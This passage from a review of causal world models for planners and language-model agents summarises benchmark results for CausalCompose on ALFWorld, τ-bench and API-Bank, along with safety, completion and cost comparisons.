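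The last row shows why the choice of variables matters. There the model first compressed its observations into variables of its own, then applied the same causal method. It did worse than all the baselines with wrappers because setting a learned variable didn't correspond to setting the intended real one. Adding the wrapper to this version recovered much of the lost performance on the smaller graphs, lowering its score from 0.68 to 0.34.

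Even the best planner was far from the true simulator. On the smaller graphs AC-LSCM recovered every arrow correctly, so the remaining errors there came from the learned mechanisms and noisy observations. The paper also withdraws an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations compared with a Transformer. The model in that version had learned a graph with no arrows, and the test had measured only whether each model could handle action values outside its training range.

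### Causal information for language-model agents

A language-model agent often works through separate tools. In an online shop, for example, it may use one tool for payments and another for deliveries. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper that appeared in October 2026, test a system called CausalCompose on such tasks. It works in three stages:

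1. Each tool's records show which actions the agent took and what changed afterwards, including changes in other tools.
2. The system looks for repeated responses with a consistent direction and delay, and adds an arrow between two tools when the evidence supports one.
3. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks its prerequisites and predicts its effects. It asks for a revision if something is missing or in conflict, then compares the result with the prediction.

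Song and Cai calculate how much evidence the second stage needs. Suppose there are 10 true arrows, the relevant action happens on half of the opportunities, the system detects 80% of the responses, and the trials are independent. Then 14 opportunities per arrow are enough to find all 10 with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't rule out false arrows. If a hidden event triggers both the payment and the delivery, repeated observations could support an arrow between them that isn't causal.

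The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and τ-bench consists of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

| Information given to the agent | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of typical sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
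| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose did best on all three, but the true graph alone gave mixed results. It barely helped on ALFWorld and did worse than the model of typical sequences on the airline tasks, so an agent can have correct causal information and still fail to use it.

The way agents received information made a large difference to their success. In a separate τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% for agents with a graph learned from records. In another comparison, immediate feedback raised success from 45% to 55%.

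It is hard to tell which part of CausalCompose produces its gains. It differs from the sequence model in its graph, its checks before each action and its feedback afterwards, and these parts may depend on each other. For example, feedback might help only if the agent has a graph to interpret it with. To separate the three effects, an experimenter would have to test all eight combinations of the parts. Song and Cai tested several partial versions, but not every combination.

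The samples are also small. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so a success rate near 50% from a single run has a standard error of about 4 points. A version with hand-written task information reached 45.5%, which is within one standard error of CausalCompose. Song and Cai advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

On API-Bank, which tests how well agents use software tools, the success rate rose only from 3.6% with the sequence model to 4.6% with a learned causal graph and 5.7% with the true graph. Even with the true graph, the agents failed almost all the tasks, so a lack of causal information can't have been their main problem.

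A simulation shows that knowing the causal graph should matter most when hidden confounding is strong. Without hidden confounding, the sequence model had an average squared error of 0.043, close to the 0.040 of a causal model given the true graph. With strong confounding, the sequence model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed the same. In another test, the causal model's advantage fell by about half as the agent's observed action became a better indicator of the hidden cause.

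### Completion, safety and cost

A planner can avoid nearly all harm by refusing to act, so a low number of violations doesn't by itself show that it is useful. All six actions were unsafe in a quarter of Madapathi's test episodes, so a perfect planner would reach the goal in 75%. With one-variable actions on the smaller graphs, AC-LSCM reached it in 73% of episodes and the VAE with its wrapper in 72.5%, so AC-LSCM didn't reduce violations by refusing to act more often. On the larger graphs both reached the goal in about 68% of episodes, and AC-LSCM again had fewer violations.

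Better predictions can also offset their own cost by preventing wasted steps. Song and Cai compared CausalCompose with the sequence model on the number of language model calls and the cost per run. The ScienceWorld figures are scores on simulated science experiments, and the others are percentages of tasks completed.

| Test | Performance | Calls per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 33.3 → 54.9 | 15.8 → 16.8 | $0.0112 → $0.0119 |
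| ALFWorld | 37.3 → 49.6 | 33.1 → 32.6 | $0.0252 → $0.0248 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.8 → 17.7 | 12.5 → 7.2 | $0.0095 → $0.0055 |

On the shop tasks, one extra call per run came with a much higher completion rate. On ScienceWorld, CausalCompose made 42% fewer calls and still scored higher. In these comparisons, there was little conflict between completing tasks and limiting calls.

An agent's objectives can conflict once safety counts as a separate objective. In the 2026 travel-planning test described earlier, MOAE's safest attempts did much worse at the task than its best-scoring ones, and the search for better attempts added to the cost. A causal model could help an agent predict such consequences for each option, but the owner would still have to decide how much task completion to give up for safety.
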